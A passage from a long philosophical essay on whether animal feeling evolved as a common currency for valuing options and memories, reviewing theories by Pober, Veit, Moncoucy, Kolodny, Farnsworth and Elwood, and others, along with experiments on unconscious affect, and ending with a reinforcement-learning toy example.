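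The rats' behavior is hard to reconcile with this account. If imagining food evoked valence that reflected their current hunger, they should have changed their lever pressing as soon as their hunger changed, without tasting anything. Carruthers could reply that the appraisal relies on stored values, and that the rats had no stored value for this food at their new level of hunger. But then the imagined valence adds little to the stored value. Another possible reply is that rats don't imagine anything when they press a lever. The account may then still be right about people and some birds.

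Carruthers also thinks valence can be unconscious. For example, someone proofreading a dull article might read the word "island" and suddenly start thinking about a holiday in the Caribbean. In his explanation, the word first activates memories of the holiday unconsciously. Their positive valence then attracts attention, which makes them conscious. So even if imagining the log evokes valence in the mouse, the mouse might not feel it.

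The rival view is that valence is a command. The philosophers Barlassina and Hayward think that a pleasant experience contains the instruction "more of me!" and an unpleasant one "less of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. An advantage of this view is that it explains why feelings move animals to act, since a command is already about doing something, while a representation of value has to feed into a decision before it can lead to action.

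Memories complicate the command view. If remembering the nuts is pleasant, the command is for more of that experience, which the mouse could obey by staying at its burrow and continuing to remember them. To go to the log, it must also expect that eating the nuts will produce a strong "more of me!" command. Carruthers grants that an animal could store such expectations and correct them using the same kind of error, so reward learning doesn't refute the command view. But he thinks the commands are unnecessary, because valence carries information about value on both views, which is enough to explain learning and choice.

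Carruthers's other objections are less convincing. He expects commands to be in brain regions that plan movements or keep goals active, whereas valence signals are found elsewhere, for instance in the ventral striatum and the amygdala. But a very general command to do something might not be in the same place as plans for particular movements. He also points out that people stare at gruesome accidents, when the command "less of me!" ought to make them look away. A defender could reply that curiosity is sometimes stronger than the command. Defenders of the command view have a favourite counterexample of their own, that a low mood needn't be about anything, so there may be nothing for it to represent as bad. Carruthers replies that the whole world seems flat to a depressed person. Who is right may not matter much for the mouse's problem, since on either view the mouse needs a stored expectation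 that lasts from one visit to the next.

### Did the storing system come first?

Pober uses this need for storage as an objection to the idea that feeling was the first common currency. Affect, whether felt or unfelt, happens at a particular time. An animal that relied on it alone to track values would have to keep feeling the value of everything it had ever met, which animals clearly don't do. Pober also thinks evaluation would be of little use without storage. If discomfort led a small Cambrian animal to find food yesterday, but the animal stored nothing about what worked, the same discomfort might only make it flop around today. He concludes that a system for storing values evolved before felt affect, though perhaps at first it couldn't correct the values it stored.

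Alonso can accept much of this, because claim 1 already puts memory and learning before feeling. But Pober's earlier system stored values as well as facts, so an ancestor with such a system would already have had a common currency. As with the worm, a defender of the hypothesis must then explain what feeling added.

The ancestor may have stored only facts, such as that there were sweet nuts under the log, with feeling supplying the value whenever it recalled them. The same thing could still get the same score twice without stored values, although Pober sees no reason why it would. A nervous system that always responded to sweetness in the same way could score the memory of sweetness consistently, just as a thermometer gives the same reading whenever the temperature is the same, without storing its readings. If the response also depended on hunger, the score would change with the animal's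 needs, which a single stored number can't do.

This works less well for values that an animal has to learn. If the nuts made the mouse ill, remembering their sweetness would not warn it. Its response to them would have to change lastingly, and such a change is itself a stored value. The bees that avoided feeders they remembered as hot might have felt something when they recalled the heat, or they might only have used a stored value.

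Feelings can also last longer than Pober's argument suggests. *Trust your gut* proposes that a bodily state can work as a memory. An animal's energy reserves reflect how much food it has found recently, and a mood might similarly reflect how well things have been going. After several narrow escapes, a mouse might stay anxious for days without storing a value for any of them. But the anxiety would make it more cautious everywhere, and wouldn't help it tell one log from another.

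The other possibility is that feeling sets the values while an older system stores them. An early version of that system might have taken r from a few fixed signals, such as those from taste receptors and nociceptors. Feeling could later have supplied a more useful r by combining the taste of the food with hunger, cold and nausea. The storage system would still have come first, as Pober says.

The ondansetron experiments help decide between these two replies. If recalling an outcome evokes a feeling that guides the choice, blocking nausea during the lever test should affect the rats' lever pressing. If feeling sets a value that another system stores, blocking nausea during the tasting should affect it, and it did. So the second reply fits the results better, and it is also the version of the hypothesis that connects feeling most clearly with memory. But it needs a reason why r should be felt.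 Pober considers the view that a system isn't really learning about reward unless pleasure provides its input. He agrees that the input helps determine what a system is learning about, but thinks unfelt affect could provide it.

### Which memories to keep

Feeling might also influence whether an animal keeps a memory. The mouse passes many logs in a night, and remembering all of them equally well would be wasteful. Moneymaker (2025), in *A valuation based theory of learning’s origin and development*, proposes that pain and pleasure mark memories as they form, and that during sleep the brain keeps the strongly marked memories and discards the rest. In this theory, emotions evolved later as a more finely graded way to mark memories. The theory predicts that researchers will find these marks and that the marks' strength will determine which memories survive sleep.

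Some evidence supports parts of this. People remember emotional experiences more vividly than neutral ones, and even jellyfish both sleep and learn. But finding the marks wouldn't show that they are felt. Moneymaker thinks they must be, because simple animals have no other way to give their memories a value, and concludes that every animal that can learn, possibly including sponges, feels pain and pleasure. If so, claim 1 is false, as it is on Berg's view. But Moneymaker overlooks ways to value memories without feeling. The learning rule assigns values by simple arithmetic, and *Aplysia*'s neurons can keep a record of injury even in a dish.

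A mark made during a meal would also go out of date when the animal's needs changed. Moneymaker's answer is that dreaming brings back new memories so that the brain can reassess their value. But Dickinson and Balleine's rats presumably slept between falling ill and getting the lever back, and they still pressed it for the sugar water until they had tasted it again.

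## Why would selection favour feeling?

In the rat experiments, an unfelt signal from the gut could have lowered the value of sugar water just as well as nausea did. So if feeling evolved to set such values (claim 5), it must have given animals some advantage over competitors that valued things without feeling. Walter Veit has tried to explain what that advantage was.

### More things to do

Veit starts with the number of alternative actions an animal's body allows, which Veit calls its degrees of freedom. An animal anchored to the seabed has few decisions to make, while one with muscles can crawl, dig, turn, grab or flee, but not all at once. Veit argues that the more degrees of freedom an animal has, the harder it is to choose what to do.

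Choosing what to do quickly becomes difficult. An animal that chooses between two actions every hour can spend ten hours in 1,024 ways (ten 2s multiplied together). With six actions, there are about 60 million ways. The best one also depends on the animal's condition. If hunger, temperature and danger each have ten levels, the animal can be in any of 1,000 conditions. Adding thirst, tiredness and injury, with ten levels each, makes that a million.

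Biologists who try to calculate the best possible life for an animal run into the same explosion of possibilities, and they usually shorten the list of actions until the calculation is manageable. Veit calls this difficulty pathological complexity and proposes to measure it by the number of variables and constraints in the calculation. He chose the name because he thinks an animal is healthy to the extent that it handles these trade-offs well, not because he thinks complicated animals are ill.

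Evolution favours animals roughly according to how many descendants they leave, but a mouse can't find out how many a trip to the log will bring. So it also needs something to aim for that it can detect now and that rises and falls with its prospects. Veit thinks this is felt valence. Food feels good and cold feels bad because, over many generations, animals that felt this way tended to leave more descendants. The mouse can then compare its options by how good they feel, without working out how many descendants each will bring. Veit calls animals that choose like this Benthamite creatures, after Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who thought pleasure and pain govern mankind.

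Mobile bodies have more possible actions, and the best sequence gets harder to find as actions and conditions multiply. But animals only have to choose well enough to outdo their rivals. The parasitoid wasp leaves its patch at about the right time without searching through possible sequences. The size of the calculation therefore shows only how hard it would be to choose perfectly, which no animal does.

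A single scale also solves less of the problem than Veit suggests. The mouse can use it to compare two outcomes once it knows what they are, but not to predict which outcomes its 60 million possible nights would lead to. A chess program has a single scale and still has to search through a great many positions. The mouse could avoid this search with a store of values, inherited or learned, that sums up where each action tends to lead. Reward learning provides such a store whether or not the values are felt.

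The step from a scale to a felt scale has the least support. Veit points out that almost all vertebrates share a dopamine system for reward and punishment, and that nematodes also use dopamine to organise their movements. This is reasonable evidence that some way of valuing things is very old. But dopamine could do the valuing without any feeling, and many biologists assume it does in nematodes.

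Veit discusses a version of this problem. Some accounts of consciousness tie its origin to the evolution of eyes, and the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker and his colleagues asked why an animal would need conscious vision if better unconscious vision would be enough. Veit agrees that this is a problem for those accounts, and argues that consciousness began with valuation instead. But Pober asks the same question about valuation. Veit says that feelings have to feel the way they do to work, but that is the claim in dispute.

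He also thinks the first valence was a general feeling of how the animal was doing at that moment, which is much simpler than a calculation of values. That makes it easier to see how it could have evolved early, but harder to see how it could rank particular actions. A mouse that feels generally bad at the mouth of its burrow doesn't learn from that feeling whether to run for the log or go back to its nest.

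Veit therefore agrees with claims 2 to 4 of the common-currency hypothesis, and with the part of claim 5 about choosing between actions. He doesn't clearly agree with claim 1. He takes reward learning as a strong hint that an animal has preferences and feelings, and thinks valence came before rich perception, whereas claim 1 puts learning and integration first.

### Did bad choices kill the first animals?

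Veit uses his theory to explain why large mobile animals became common only in the Cambrian. Some animals already crawled on the seafloor in the preceding period, the Ediacaran. Their fossils appear in what palaeontologists call the White Sea group, but most are missing from the later Nama group. Veit suspects that these animals failed because they could do more and more things but had no efficient way of choosing among them. On his account, Cambrian animals had a felt common currency for comparing their options, so they benefited from being able to do more.

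*Environmental drivers of the first major animal extinction* (2022) finds that about 80% of the White Sea group is absent from the Nama. Poor sampling is unlikely to explain this, because Nama fossils come from similar environments and latitudes. The survivors tended to have a large surface area for their volume, which would have helped them absorb oxygen from the water, so the paper suggests that oxygen levels fell. Scott Evans, who led the research, said in Virginia Tech's announcement (2022) that animals whose bodies and behaviour required a lot of oxygen seemed to have been hit particularly hard.

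Moving around takes oxygen, so a shortage would have killed off active animals even if they had made perfect decisions. Their loss therefore doesn't favour Veit's explanation over the oxygen explanation. The pattern in the survivors' shapes supports the oxygen explanation, since there is no obvious reason why a flatter animal should make better decisions.

Not everyone accepts that an environmental catastrophe caused the losses. *Metacommunity analyses show an increase in ecological specialisation throughout the Ediacaran period* (2022) argues that a catastrophe should have left mainly generalists, whereas the Nama communities seem to have been more specialised than the earlier ones. *Causes and consequences of end-Ediacaran extinction* (2023) treats the causes and severity of the losses as open questions. Other explanations therefore remain possible, but none of this evidence is about how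 the animals made decisions.

The order of events also doesn't fit Veit's explanation neatly. According to the Geological Society of America's *New Discovery of Younger Ediacaran Biota*, the Avalon group lasted throughout the White Sea interval, so it didn't fail before the next group appeared. *Increase in metazoan ecosystem engineering prior to the Ediacaran–Cambrian boundary* (2019) reports that animals in what is now Namibia disturbed the seabed more and more towards the end of the Ediacaran, when mobile animals should have been struggling. Davies, Darroch and colleagues (2026) describe possible late relatives of *Dickinsonia*, one of the best-known Ediacaran animals, from the same region about 539 million years ago, around the start of the Cambrian.

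A simpler objection is that Veit himself describes most Ediacaran animals as plant-like, with hardly any actions to choose from, and an animal that stays in one place can't have died out because it chose badly or too slowly. His explanation could apply only to the ones that crawled. Even for them, selection would have acted on each new movement as it appeared. If crawling had done more harm than good, the crawlers should have lost out to less active relatives before crawling became common. A later change in the environment could have made crawling harmful, but then that change would explain much of why they died out. Veit's theory doesn't depend on this piece of history and is probably stronger without it.

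### What does feeling cost?

If feeling were useful and required no extra resources, one might expect nearly every animal to have it. Alonso and Schuck-Paim therefore ask when its benefits would outweigh its demands on the animal. They think even the simplest feeling needs integration, valuation and modulation. Modulation adjusts how strong a signal is, how long it lasts and how far it dominates the others. In the mouse, it might make the signal from a weasel's smell override hunger for a few minutes and then fade. An animal has to grow the circuits for all three, supply them with energy and coordinate them with the rest of its nervous system.

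Feeling may take little energy in an animal with a large brain. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, but Alonso and Schuck-Paim attribute this high energy use to cognition, and think basic feelings may depend on fairly compact and ancient brain systems. Even a compact system could be a burden for a very small animal. A circuit of 1,000 neurons would be a tiny addition to a mouse's brain but would more than quadruple the number of neurons in *C. elegans*.

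"Sentience as a Common Currency: Did Feeling Evolve to Value Signals and Memories?" counts as a benefit only what feeling adds to what control without feeling can already do. An animal gains this benefit only if it lives long enough to use what it learns, has alternatives to choose from, and lives in surroundings unpredictable enough that inherited rules fail.

A hypothetical small animal lives for ten days and can either cling to a rock or let go. (The numbers here are invented. Alonso and Schuck-Paim don't quantify the benefits and drawbacks of feeling, partly because people could adjust the numbers afterwards to explain anything.) The animal makes ten choices a day, or 100 in its life. An inherited rule such as "let go when the water gets too warm" is right 95% of the time, and felt valuation would raise that to 97%. If each correct choice gains the animal one unit of energy, feeling gains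 it 2 more units over its life. If the circuits for feeling take 5 units to grow and 0.1 a day to run, they use 6 units in total, so the animal is better off without them.

A crow that lives for ten years and also makes ten choices a day would make 36,500 in all. It has many foods, hiding places and rivals to keep track of, and they change from year to year. If inherited rules get 60% of its choices right and felt valuation gets 80%, felt valuation gains the crow 7,300 units. Even if the circuits take 500 units to grow and 1 a day to run, they use only 4,150 over its lifetime, leaving a net gain of 3,150.

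A harder test than the comparison with inherited rules is to compare the crow with another crow that learns and weighs its options without feeling anything. If the unfeeling crow also gets 80% right and uses the same number of units, feeling gives the first crow no advantage. If the unfeeling crow gets 79% right, feeling is worth 365 units, and selection will favour it provided that it uses less than 365 units more than the unfelt system. The example therefore explains why the crow should have flexible valuation and the animal on the rock might not. It doesn't settle whether the crow's valuation should be felt, because nobody knows whether feeling improves accuracy by that extra percentage point.

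A system without feeling that did the crow's job would also need integration, valuation and modulation, and the worm has simple versions of all three. The only drawbacks that count against feeling are those it adds to the drawbacks of these processes, and there could be none. If feeling is just what certain valuation circuits do, then it has no separate drawback or benefit, and selection favoured the circuits. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025) describes, without adopting, the more deflationary view that consciousness has no adaptive value of its own and has survived by chance or as a by-product of complex brains.

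The framework is still useful for comparing species, though lifespan can be misleading. A worker bumblebee lives only a few weeks, but it visits huge numbers of flowers whose value it has to learn, so it may have more use for flexible valuation than a long-lived animal that rarely has to choose. Veit similarly thinks the hard trade-offs bees face make it less strange to attribute feelings to them, despite their short lives.

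### Signals inside the animal

In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) propose that feelings are private signals of adaptive value, meaning that they roughly guide an animal towards what helps it survive and reproduce. Hunger, for example, indicates both that the animal's condition is bad and that it should look for food. The signal is private because the animal itself uses it, whereas peahens, not the peacock, use his tail to judge his health. A private signal is useful only if other systems in the brain can respond to it, so they think the signals and those systems must have evolved together.

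Their best evidence comes from people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage. These people notice an injury and can locate it, but they aren't bothered by it and may do little to protect themselves, even when it could cause lasting harm. Detecting damage is evidently not enough to make them look after their bodies. But the brain damage may have disrupted an unfelt valuation system as well as the unpleasant feeling, and the loss of that valuation could explain their behaviour.

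Moncoucy and colleagues also cite experiments in which people failed to learn how to respond to a shape unless they were aware of it. They conclude that even such simple learning depends on consciousness in humans, and suggest that rewards probably have to be felt to guide more complicated behaviour. If that were true of all animals, it would be a problem for claim 1. But being aware of a shape is different from enjoying a reward, and findings in people may not apply to sea slugs.

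Moncoucy and colleagues agree with the common-currency hypothesis that animals compare options by valence, but they extend it by arguing that the signal later became a goal. Sweetness once led people to scarce, energy-rich food, and now people eat sweets for the taste even when doing so harms them. People also masturbate for the pleasure of sex, though it produces no offspring. Moncoucy and colleagues concede that an unconscious system could in principle have signalled value, but they think such behaviour can't be fully explained without the experience, because people do it for the experience.

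That describes people well, but it is a weaker argument about why feeling evolved, because an unfelt signal could become a goal too. For example, a rat that gives up food for electrical stimulation of its brain may simply be repeating whatever produced a strong reward signal. The pursuit of useless pleasures also can't be why selection favoured feeling, since it is a side effect and sometimes a harmful one.

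Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, start from the objection that a signal needn't be felt. Information about damage can make an animal withdraw, learn to avoid the cause and work out which of its actions led to the damage, without the animal feeling pain. They conclude that if pain has a special function, it must be something other than carrying this information, and they suggest that pain serves as a penalty.

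Biologists have long argued that some signals are reliable because producing them uses up a lot of resources. A weak peacock can't spare the resources to grow a huge tail, so a huge tail is hard to fake. In the model Kolodny and colleagues propose, the brain contains many competing plans of action, and each has something like a score that reflects how much confidence it has earned. To take control of the body, a plan has to give up some of this score, and that loss is the pain.

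Suppose the mouse has to get past brambles to reach the log. Its plan to push through has a balance of 10, and its plan to dig underneath has 3. Because of the thorns, a plan must spend 4 to go ahead. Only the first plan has enough, so the mouse pushes through and that plan's balance drops to 6. If the mouse finds nuts, the plan might earn 5 and rise to 11. If it finds none and tries again with the same result, the balance drops to 2, which is too low for a third attempt. Plans that are often wrong lose their influence, while a plan that has worked before can keep the mouse going through some pain towards a larger reward.

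This idea competes with the common-currency hypothesis on claims 4 and 5. The model includes a common currency, a single number that sums up how well things are going, but that number is ordinary information and drives ordinary reward learning. Pain belongs to a separate account. Unlike the currency hypothesis, the idea also predicts brain activity that tracks a plan's balance, differs from activity that tracks reward, and falls when the animal is in pain.

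Kolodny and colleagues argue that costly signals help to prevent mistakes as well as dishonesty, so they can be useful even between plans in the same brain, which all do badly if the mouse dies. The more serious difficulty is that a brain could subtract 4 from 10 without feeling pain. Kolodny and colleagues accept that pain doesn't necessarily work better than simply wiring the brain to suppress a bad plan. Evolution may have arrived at the painful method by chance and then been unable to abandon it. Selection might then maintain pain even though an unfelt alternative would have worked just as well.

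### Looking ahead and staying together

Farnsworth and Elwood (2023) argue in *Why it hurts* that pain is useful only to animals that can choose freely. If an animal follows a rule like "in this state, do that", the rule already determines its response to an injury, and pain would add nothing. Pain becomes useful when the animal predicts what each of its options would lead to and compares the results. Pain gives the injury a lot of weight in that comparison without dictating the choice, so an animal with a damaged leg can still run from a predator. They think this comparison needs a common currency, and suggest that a hormone level could serve as one.

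Elwood's hermit crabs have been cited as evidence that animals have options. Of 123 crabs that received the same shock, 61 left their shells. Of those 61, 29 groomed the shocked part of the abdomen, and 57 later went back into the shell. A few crabs tried to climb the wall or rapped on the shell as they would in a fight. But the variation was between crabs, and each crab might have been following a fixed rule with its own threshold.

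Another experiment is better evidence that crabs look ahead. Land hermit crabs walking down a corridor turned their shells before they reached an obstacle. When experimenters attached a plastic plate to the shell, making it harder to get past the obstacle, the crabs turned further on their first attempt. They seem to have predicted the problem, although nothing in the corridor hurt them.

Farnsworth and Elwood support the common-currency hypothesis more directly than anyone except Cabanac and Veit. They also extend it to predicted outcomes, so the currency has to value things that the animal isn't sensing yet and usually predicts from memory. In *The function(s) of consciousness*, Lacalli (2024) also comes close to Alonso's view, arguing that consciousness probably first evolved to make an animal's motivation more responsive, through memory, to its past.

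The weak point in the argument is the step from free choice to pain. Farnsworth and Elwood accept that a machine could anticipate the future without needing pain. They think free choice is different because the whole organism evaluates its options, and because there are too many possible states for a fixed set of rules. This may be a reason to expect learning and a flexible scale for comparing options, but a large, flexible system might still feel nothing.

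Farnsworth and Elwood's view fits the cost and benefit framework well. Oysters and mussels descend from animals that moved around, but as adults they stay fixed in place and can do little about an injury. Farnsworth and Elwood suggest that such animals might not benefit from pain, and that some lineages may have lost it when they stopped moving around.

Most of these accounts could apply to an animal that lived alone. In *The social origins of consciousness*, Andrews and Miller (2025) think feeling first evolved to keep groups together. Early animals already lived in groups, which gave them some protection, and staying together was easy because they moved slowly and predictably, if at all. Then muscles made animals faster, and memory and decision-making made them harder to predict. Groups would have scattered just as predators were becoming dangerous. Animals that felt bad when they were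 alone would have paid attention to their companions, learned to predict them and stayed close.

The order of events fits claim 1, because memory and decision-making create the problem that feeling solves. But Andrews and Miller disagree with claim 5 about feeling's original function. On their account, feeling first made one kind of signal matter, and any use it had for comparing food with cold or danger came later. They accept that consciousness has since acquired other functions. *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (2025) also starts with a single kind of feeling, but proposes bodily pain, which signals an animal to fight or flee and needs very little processing to do so.

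Andrews and Miller point out that the brain systems for pain and for social life overlap. For example, the brain's own opioids regulate both. They also argue that if feeling evolved for social life, isolation should be among the worst things an animal can feel. They cite experiments in which rats preferred company to chocolate, hamsters pushed heavy doors to reach company, and trout put up with increasingly strong electric shocks to be near another fish.

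This shows that company matters a great deal to many animals today, but that is weak evidence about what the first feelings were for. A species that has lived in groups for millions of years should value company highly whatever feeling originally did. Other needs can also matter more than company. Few animals would choose it over air, and goldfish, unlike trout, didn't accept shocks for it. In another experiment, which Farnsworth and Elwood describe, goldfish did spend more time in a part of the tank where they got shocks if they fed there, and the hungrier they were, the longer they stayed.

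The trout's behaviour also poses a problem for the idea that social feeling and a common currency are competing explanations. A trout that accepts a weak shock, and then a stronger one, to be near another fish may be weighing company against pain. If so, the loneliness that Andrews and Miller put at the origin of feeling is one of the things trout weigh on a common scale.

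## Could the same currency work without being felt?

A trout that accepts electric shocks to stay near another fish has to compare the shocks with the company somehow. It might do this by feeling hurt and lonely, or its nervous system might make the comparison without any feeling. Pober's objection to claim 4, that the currency is felt, has four premises:

1. Animals that move around need a common currency.
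2. Unfelt affect and reward learning can each provide one.
3. Unfelt affect does the same job as felt affect but is simpler and uses fewer resources, and reward learning can also store values, which affect can't.
4. Other things being equal, selection favours whatever does the job with fewer resources.

Pober concludes that the need for a currency doesn't explain why animals feel, and that an unfelt currency probably evolved before a felt one. Premises 1 and 2 are enough for the first conclusion. If either of two mechanisms would meet a need, the need alone can't explain why an animal has one and not the other, just as having to get to work doesn't explain why someone cycles when they could take the bus. The second conclusion also needs premises 3 and 4.

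Claim 4 could still be true, because animals might have a felt currency even though an unfelt one would have worked.

Pober identifies affect by what it does, so a state that did everything pleasure does would count as affect even if no one felt it. Such unfelt affect would be analogous to blindsight. The main evidence that it exists is an experiment in which people drank more after being shown smiles they didn't notice.

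### Hidden faces and a soft drink

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, showed 39 students a happy, angry or neutral face for 16 milliseconds. A neutral face then replaced it for 400 milliseconds, and the students had to say whether this visible face was male or female. After eight such trials, they rated their mood either before or after pouring themselves as much of a lemon-lime drink as they wanted.

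Very thirsty students poured an estimated 37 millilitres after angry faces, 58 after neutral ones and 79 after happy ones. They drank 12, 29 and 46 millilitres, respectively. The faces had no significant effect on students who weren't thirsty, and they didn't significantly change anyone's mood ratings. The thirsty students' ratings were slightly lower after happy faces, though this could easily have been chance.

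In a second experiment, 29 students took one sip and said how much they would pay for a can. Thirsty students who answered straight away offered about 38 cents after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. When students filled in a mood questionnaire before rating the drink, the faces made no difference to the price. The faces also had no significant effect on any of the questionnaire's 20 items, such as "excited" and "hostile".

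Winkielman and colleagues suggest that thirst gives the drink a value and the faces multiply it. If the drink is worth 10 to a thirsty person and 1 to someone who isn't thirsty, a smile that raises its value by half adds 5 for the first person and only 0.5 for the second. The faces had nothing to do with the drink, so their effect on its value suggests a general signal of good or bad, which is roughly how a common currency might work.

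However, the signal doesn't seem to do everything that pleasure does. According to Pober, thirsty students in the second experiment wanted more of the drink and would pay more for it after happy faces, but they didn't rate it as more delicious. This looks more like unfelt wanting than unfelt enjoyment. Either could influence a choice, but only unfelt enjoyment would show that pleasure can occur without being felt. The effect on what they would pay also seems to have worn off in the time it took to fill in a questionnaire, whereas hunger can influence an animal for hours.

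### How well do the results hold up?

The experiments were small, and the effect on drinking appeared only when thirst was taken into account. When the researchers later showed the same students faces with the opposite expression, the faces had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that the students may have got used to the faces.

The same lead author partly repeated the study in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words* (Winkielman and Gogolushko, 2018), which showed 50 students faces for either 10 or 200 milliseconds. The students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, and again the effect came from the thirsty students. But the faces didn't change what the students would pay. In a second experiment with 48 students and clearly visible pictures, pleasant pictures increased drinking, but thirst made no difference. Winkielman and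 Gogolushko call the conclusion that faces leave mood unchanged "very tentative" because establishing it would ideally take much larger samples.

Research on hidden emotional images has a poor record more generally. Replication Index's *Unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021) examines an influential 1993 study by Murphy and Zajonc, in which people liked Chinese characters more after a hidden smile. In one of its experiments, all four differences tested in a group of 16 people were significant, each by a fairly small margin. Normally, at least one would have missed significance by chance. Across the wider literature on hidden images and words, about 90% of published results are significant, but Replication Index estimates that studies this weak should produce significant results only about 13% of the time, so many failures have probably gone unpublished. This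 analysis doesn't cover the drink experiments, but it is a reason to be cautious about small positive results of the same kind.

Stricter tests have tended to find less influence from unseen images. Lohse and Overgaard (2019), in *Emotional priming depends on the degree of conscious experience*, asked people to rate how clearly they had seen each face on a four-point scale, instead of just asking whether they had seen it. The more clearly people had seen a face, the more it affected their rating of a Chinese character, and faces they reported no experience of had no effect. With only 14 participants, the experiment could have missed a weak effect. *Remaking "The Unconscious" Paradigm, Act I* describes experiments that adjusted the images for each person until that person could not perceive them. These images changed neither behaviour nor bodily responses such as sweating and heart rate, and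 the statistical evidence favoured no effect.

*Degree and Complexity of Non-conscious Emotional Information Processing*, a review, finds considerable evidence that people process hidden emotional images, but reports that only a minority of studies ensured people were unaware of them. So the drink experiments provide some evidence of unfelt affect, but not enough to show that it can serve the same function as felt affect.

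### Learning about symbols that nobody saw

Pober also argues that reward learning can happen unconsciously. *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008) tested this with a gambling game. On each trial, a symbol appeared briefly between two masking patterns, and the player chose a safe response or a risky one. After the risky response, one symbol led to winning £1, another to losing £1 and a third to nothing. The players couldn't see the symbols, so the researchers told them to follow their intuition.

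By the end, the 20 players made the right choice 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But when the researchers flashed two hidden symbols and asked whether they were the same, the players were right only 48% of the time. Activity in the ventral striatum, one of the regions where other studies have found value signals, followed the values and prediction errors that a standard learning rule would produce. When the players later saw the symbols uncovered, they preferred those that had led to wins.

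But the players could see whether they had won or lost. They may have felt pleased when they won a pound, and this feeling could have set the value of a symbol they hadn't seen. The result therefore fits the idea that feeling sets values and an unfelt system stores them. It shows that people can learn the value of something they don't consciously perceive, but not that they can learn from a reward they don't feel.

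The finding that people can learn from hidden symbols is also disputed. In *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, people took the gamble about 65% of the time after a hidden symbol that predicted a win and 40% after one that predicted a loss. But *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* cites later studies in which such learning failed once researchers rigorously controlled for awareness.

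Other experiments hide the reward instead. *How the brain translates money into force* (2007) reports that people exerted more force when more money was at stake, even when they couldn't report how much it was. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review written for the debate about pain in fish, describes former opioid addicts who pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they couldn't feel them. These doses come closer to an unfelt reward. But the review points out that people in experiments like these had been told what to do, and it isn't known whether they could have learned the task from such rewards alone.

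### Unreported or unfelt?

All these experiments rely on people's reports of what they felt. Someone might not report a feeling because it was weak or brief, or because the question was about something else. Thirsty students in the drink experiment rated their general mood, but nobody asked them how appealing the drink was before they poured it. A smile might have made the drink look more inviting without making anyone happier overall. Winkielman and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a change in mood, though they think it unlikely, since the reaction was strong enough to change how much people drank.

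People can also have an experience without noticing it at the time. At a party, you might realise a moment later that you had heard a remark in a nearby conversation. Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues (2012), in *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence*, argue that students in the drink experiment may have experienced the hidden faces in this faint way. The students did no better than chance at picking the hidden face from a pair. But both faces in each pair had the same expression, so the test didn't show whether students could tell a smile from a frown, which people in Murphy and Zajonc's study had been able to do.

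Shevrin and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether affect can be unconscious, and designed experiments together. They flashed pleasant or unpleasant words so briefly that people couldn't tell whether anything had appeared. Switching from unpleasant to pleasant words made people feel more powerful, and the opposite switch made them feel less powerful, but neither changed how pleasant their mood was. A second experiment had the same result. If the researchers had asked only about pleasantness, they would have found no conscious change. The drink questionnaire did include the word "strong", and the students' answers to it hardly differed between happy and angry faces.

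None of this shows that the students felt anything. If defenders of claim 4 appealed to unnoticed feelings whenever an experiment found no feeling, no experiment could count against the claim. But it would be just as mistaken to treat every unreported feeling as absent, since mice couldn't report feelings even if they had them.

Even a clear case of unfelt affect in people wouldn't show that unfelt affect evolved first. The students had spent about 20 years seeing smiles in pleasant situations. A hidden smile might influence them only because they learned its value through feeling, much as a habit can continue after the pleasure that trained it has gone. *Unconscious emotion* (Winkielman and Berridge, 2004) suggests that the systems behind basic affective reactions evolved before those for conscious awareness. That would support Pober's order of events, but experiments on adults can't establish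 it.

### Feelings as explanations

Even if the mouse feels hungry whenever it looks for food, the hunger might not cause the search. According to the "sense making sense" hypothesis, feelings inform an animal about the causes of its behaviour without causing it. When a person touches a hotplate, a reflex pulls the hand away before they feel pain. On this view, pain is how the brain explains to itself why the hand moved.

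The proposed mechanism uses two kinds of prediction. Suppose the smell of weasel is about to make the mouse freeze. One circuit gets a copy of the signals driving the behaviour and predicts the command to the muscles. Another infers what probably caused the predicted command, and the mouse experiences this inference as fear. Both predictions are fast enough for the mouse to feel fear before it freezes, which would explain why fear seems to cause freezing.

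Defenders of the hypothesis point out that people readily invent causes for what they do. In one experiment, researchers showed the instruction to stand up only to the right hemisphere of a man whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. He stood up and said he needed to stretch, because his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the instruction. In another case, electrical stimulation of the brain during surgery made a patient laugh and feel amused, and the patient said something in the operating theatre was funny.

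These cases show that people can give wrong explanations for their actions, but they don't show that hunger has no effect on eating. Reflexes are also a poor model for the mouse's decision at its burrow, which depends on several needs and a memory. Pain that comes too late to make a person pull their hand off a hotplate can still affect whether they touch it again.

The proposed mechanism also has a problem, because in it the brain feeds its prediction of the cause back into the circuits that control movement, where the prediction can adjust behaviour. If the feeling is that prediction, it helps to cause behaviour. If the feeling is something further, it needs some other effect for selection to favour it, since an explanation that didn't change what the animal did wouldn't help it survive. The hypothesis is still useful as an alternative to claim 4. The mouse might compare food with danger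 on an unfelt scale, and its feelings might only represent the result.

### A number that steers behaviour

Artificial systems are a simpler example of an unfelt currency. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a number called the reward. Alonso and Schuck-Paim compare animals with such programs, and with large language models, to separate skilled control from feeling. They see no evidence that the programs experience anything, and regard the programs' rewards and penalties as numbers used for learning and choosing.

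Suppose a program controls a simulated mouse and weighs food, cold and danger on one scale. The program gets 10 points when the mouse finds food, and loses half a point for each minute the mouse spends in the cold and 50 points if a weasel catches it. If a trip for food takes ten minutes and carries a 20% chance of being caught, the expected score is 10 − 5 − 10 = −5. Staying in the nest scores zero, so a program that has learned these values keeps the mouse in. If the chance of being caught drops to 5%, the expected score rises to 10 − 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the program sends the mouse out.

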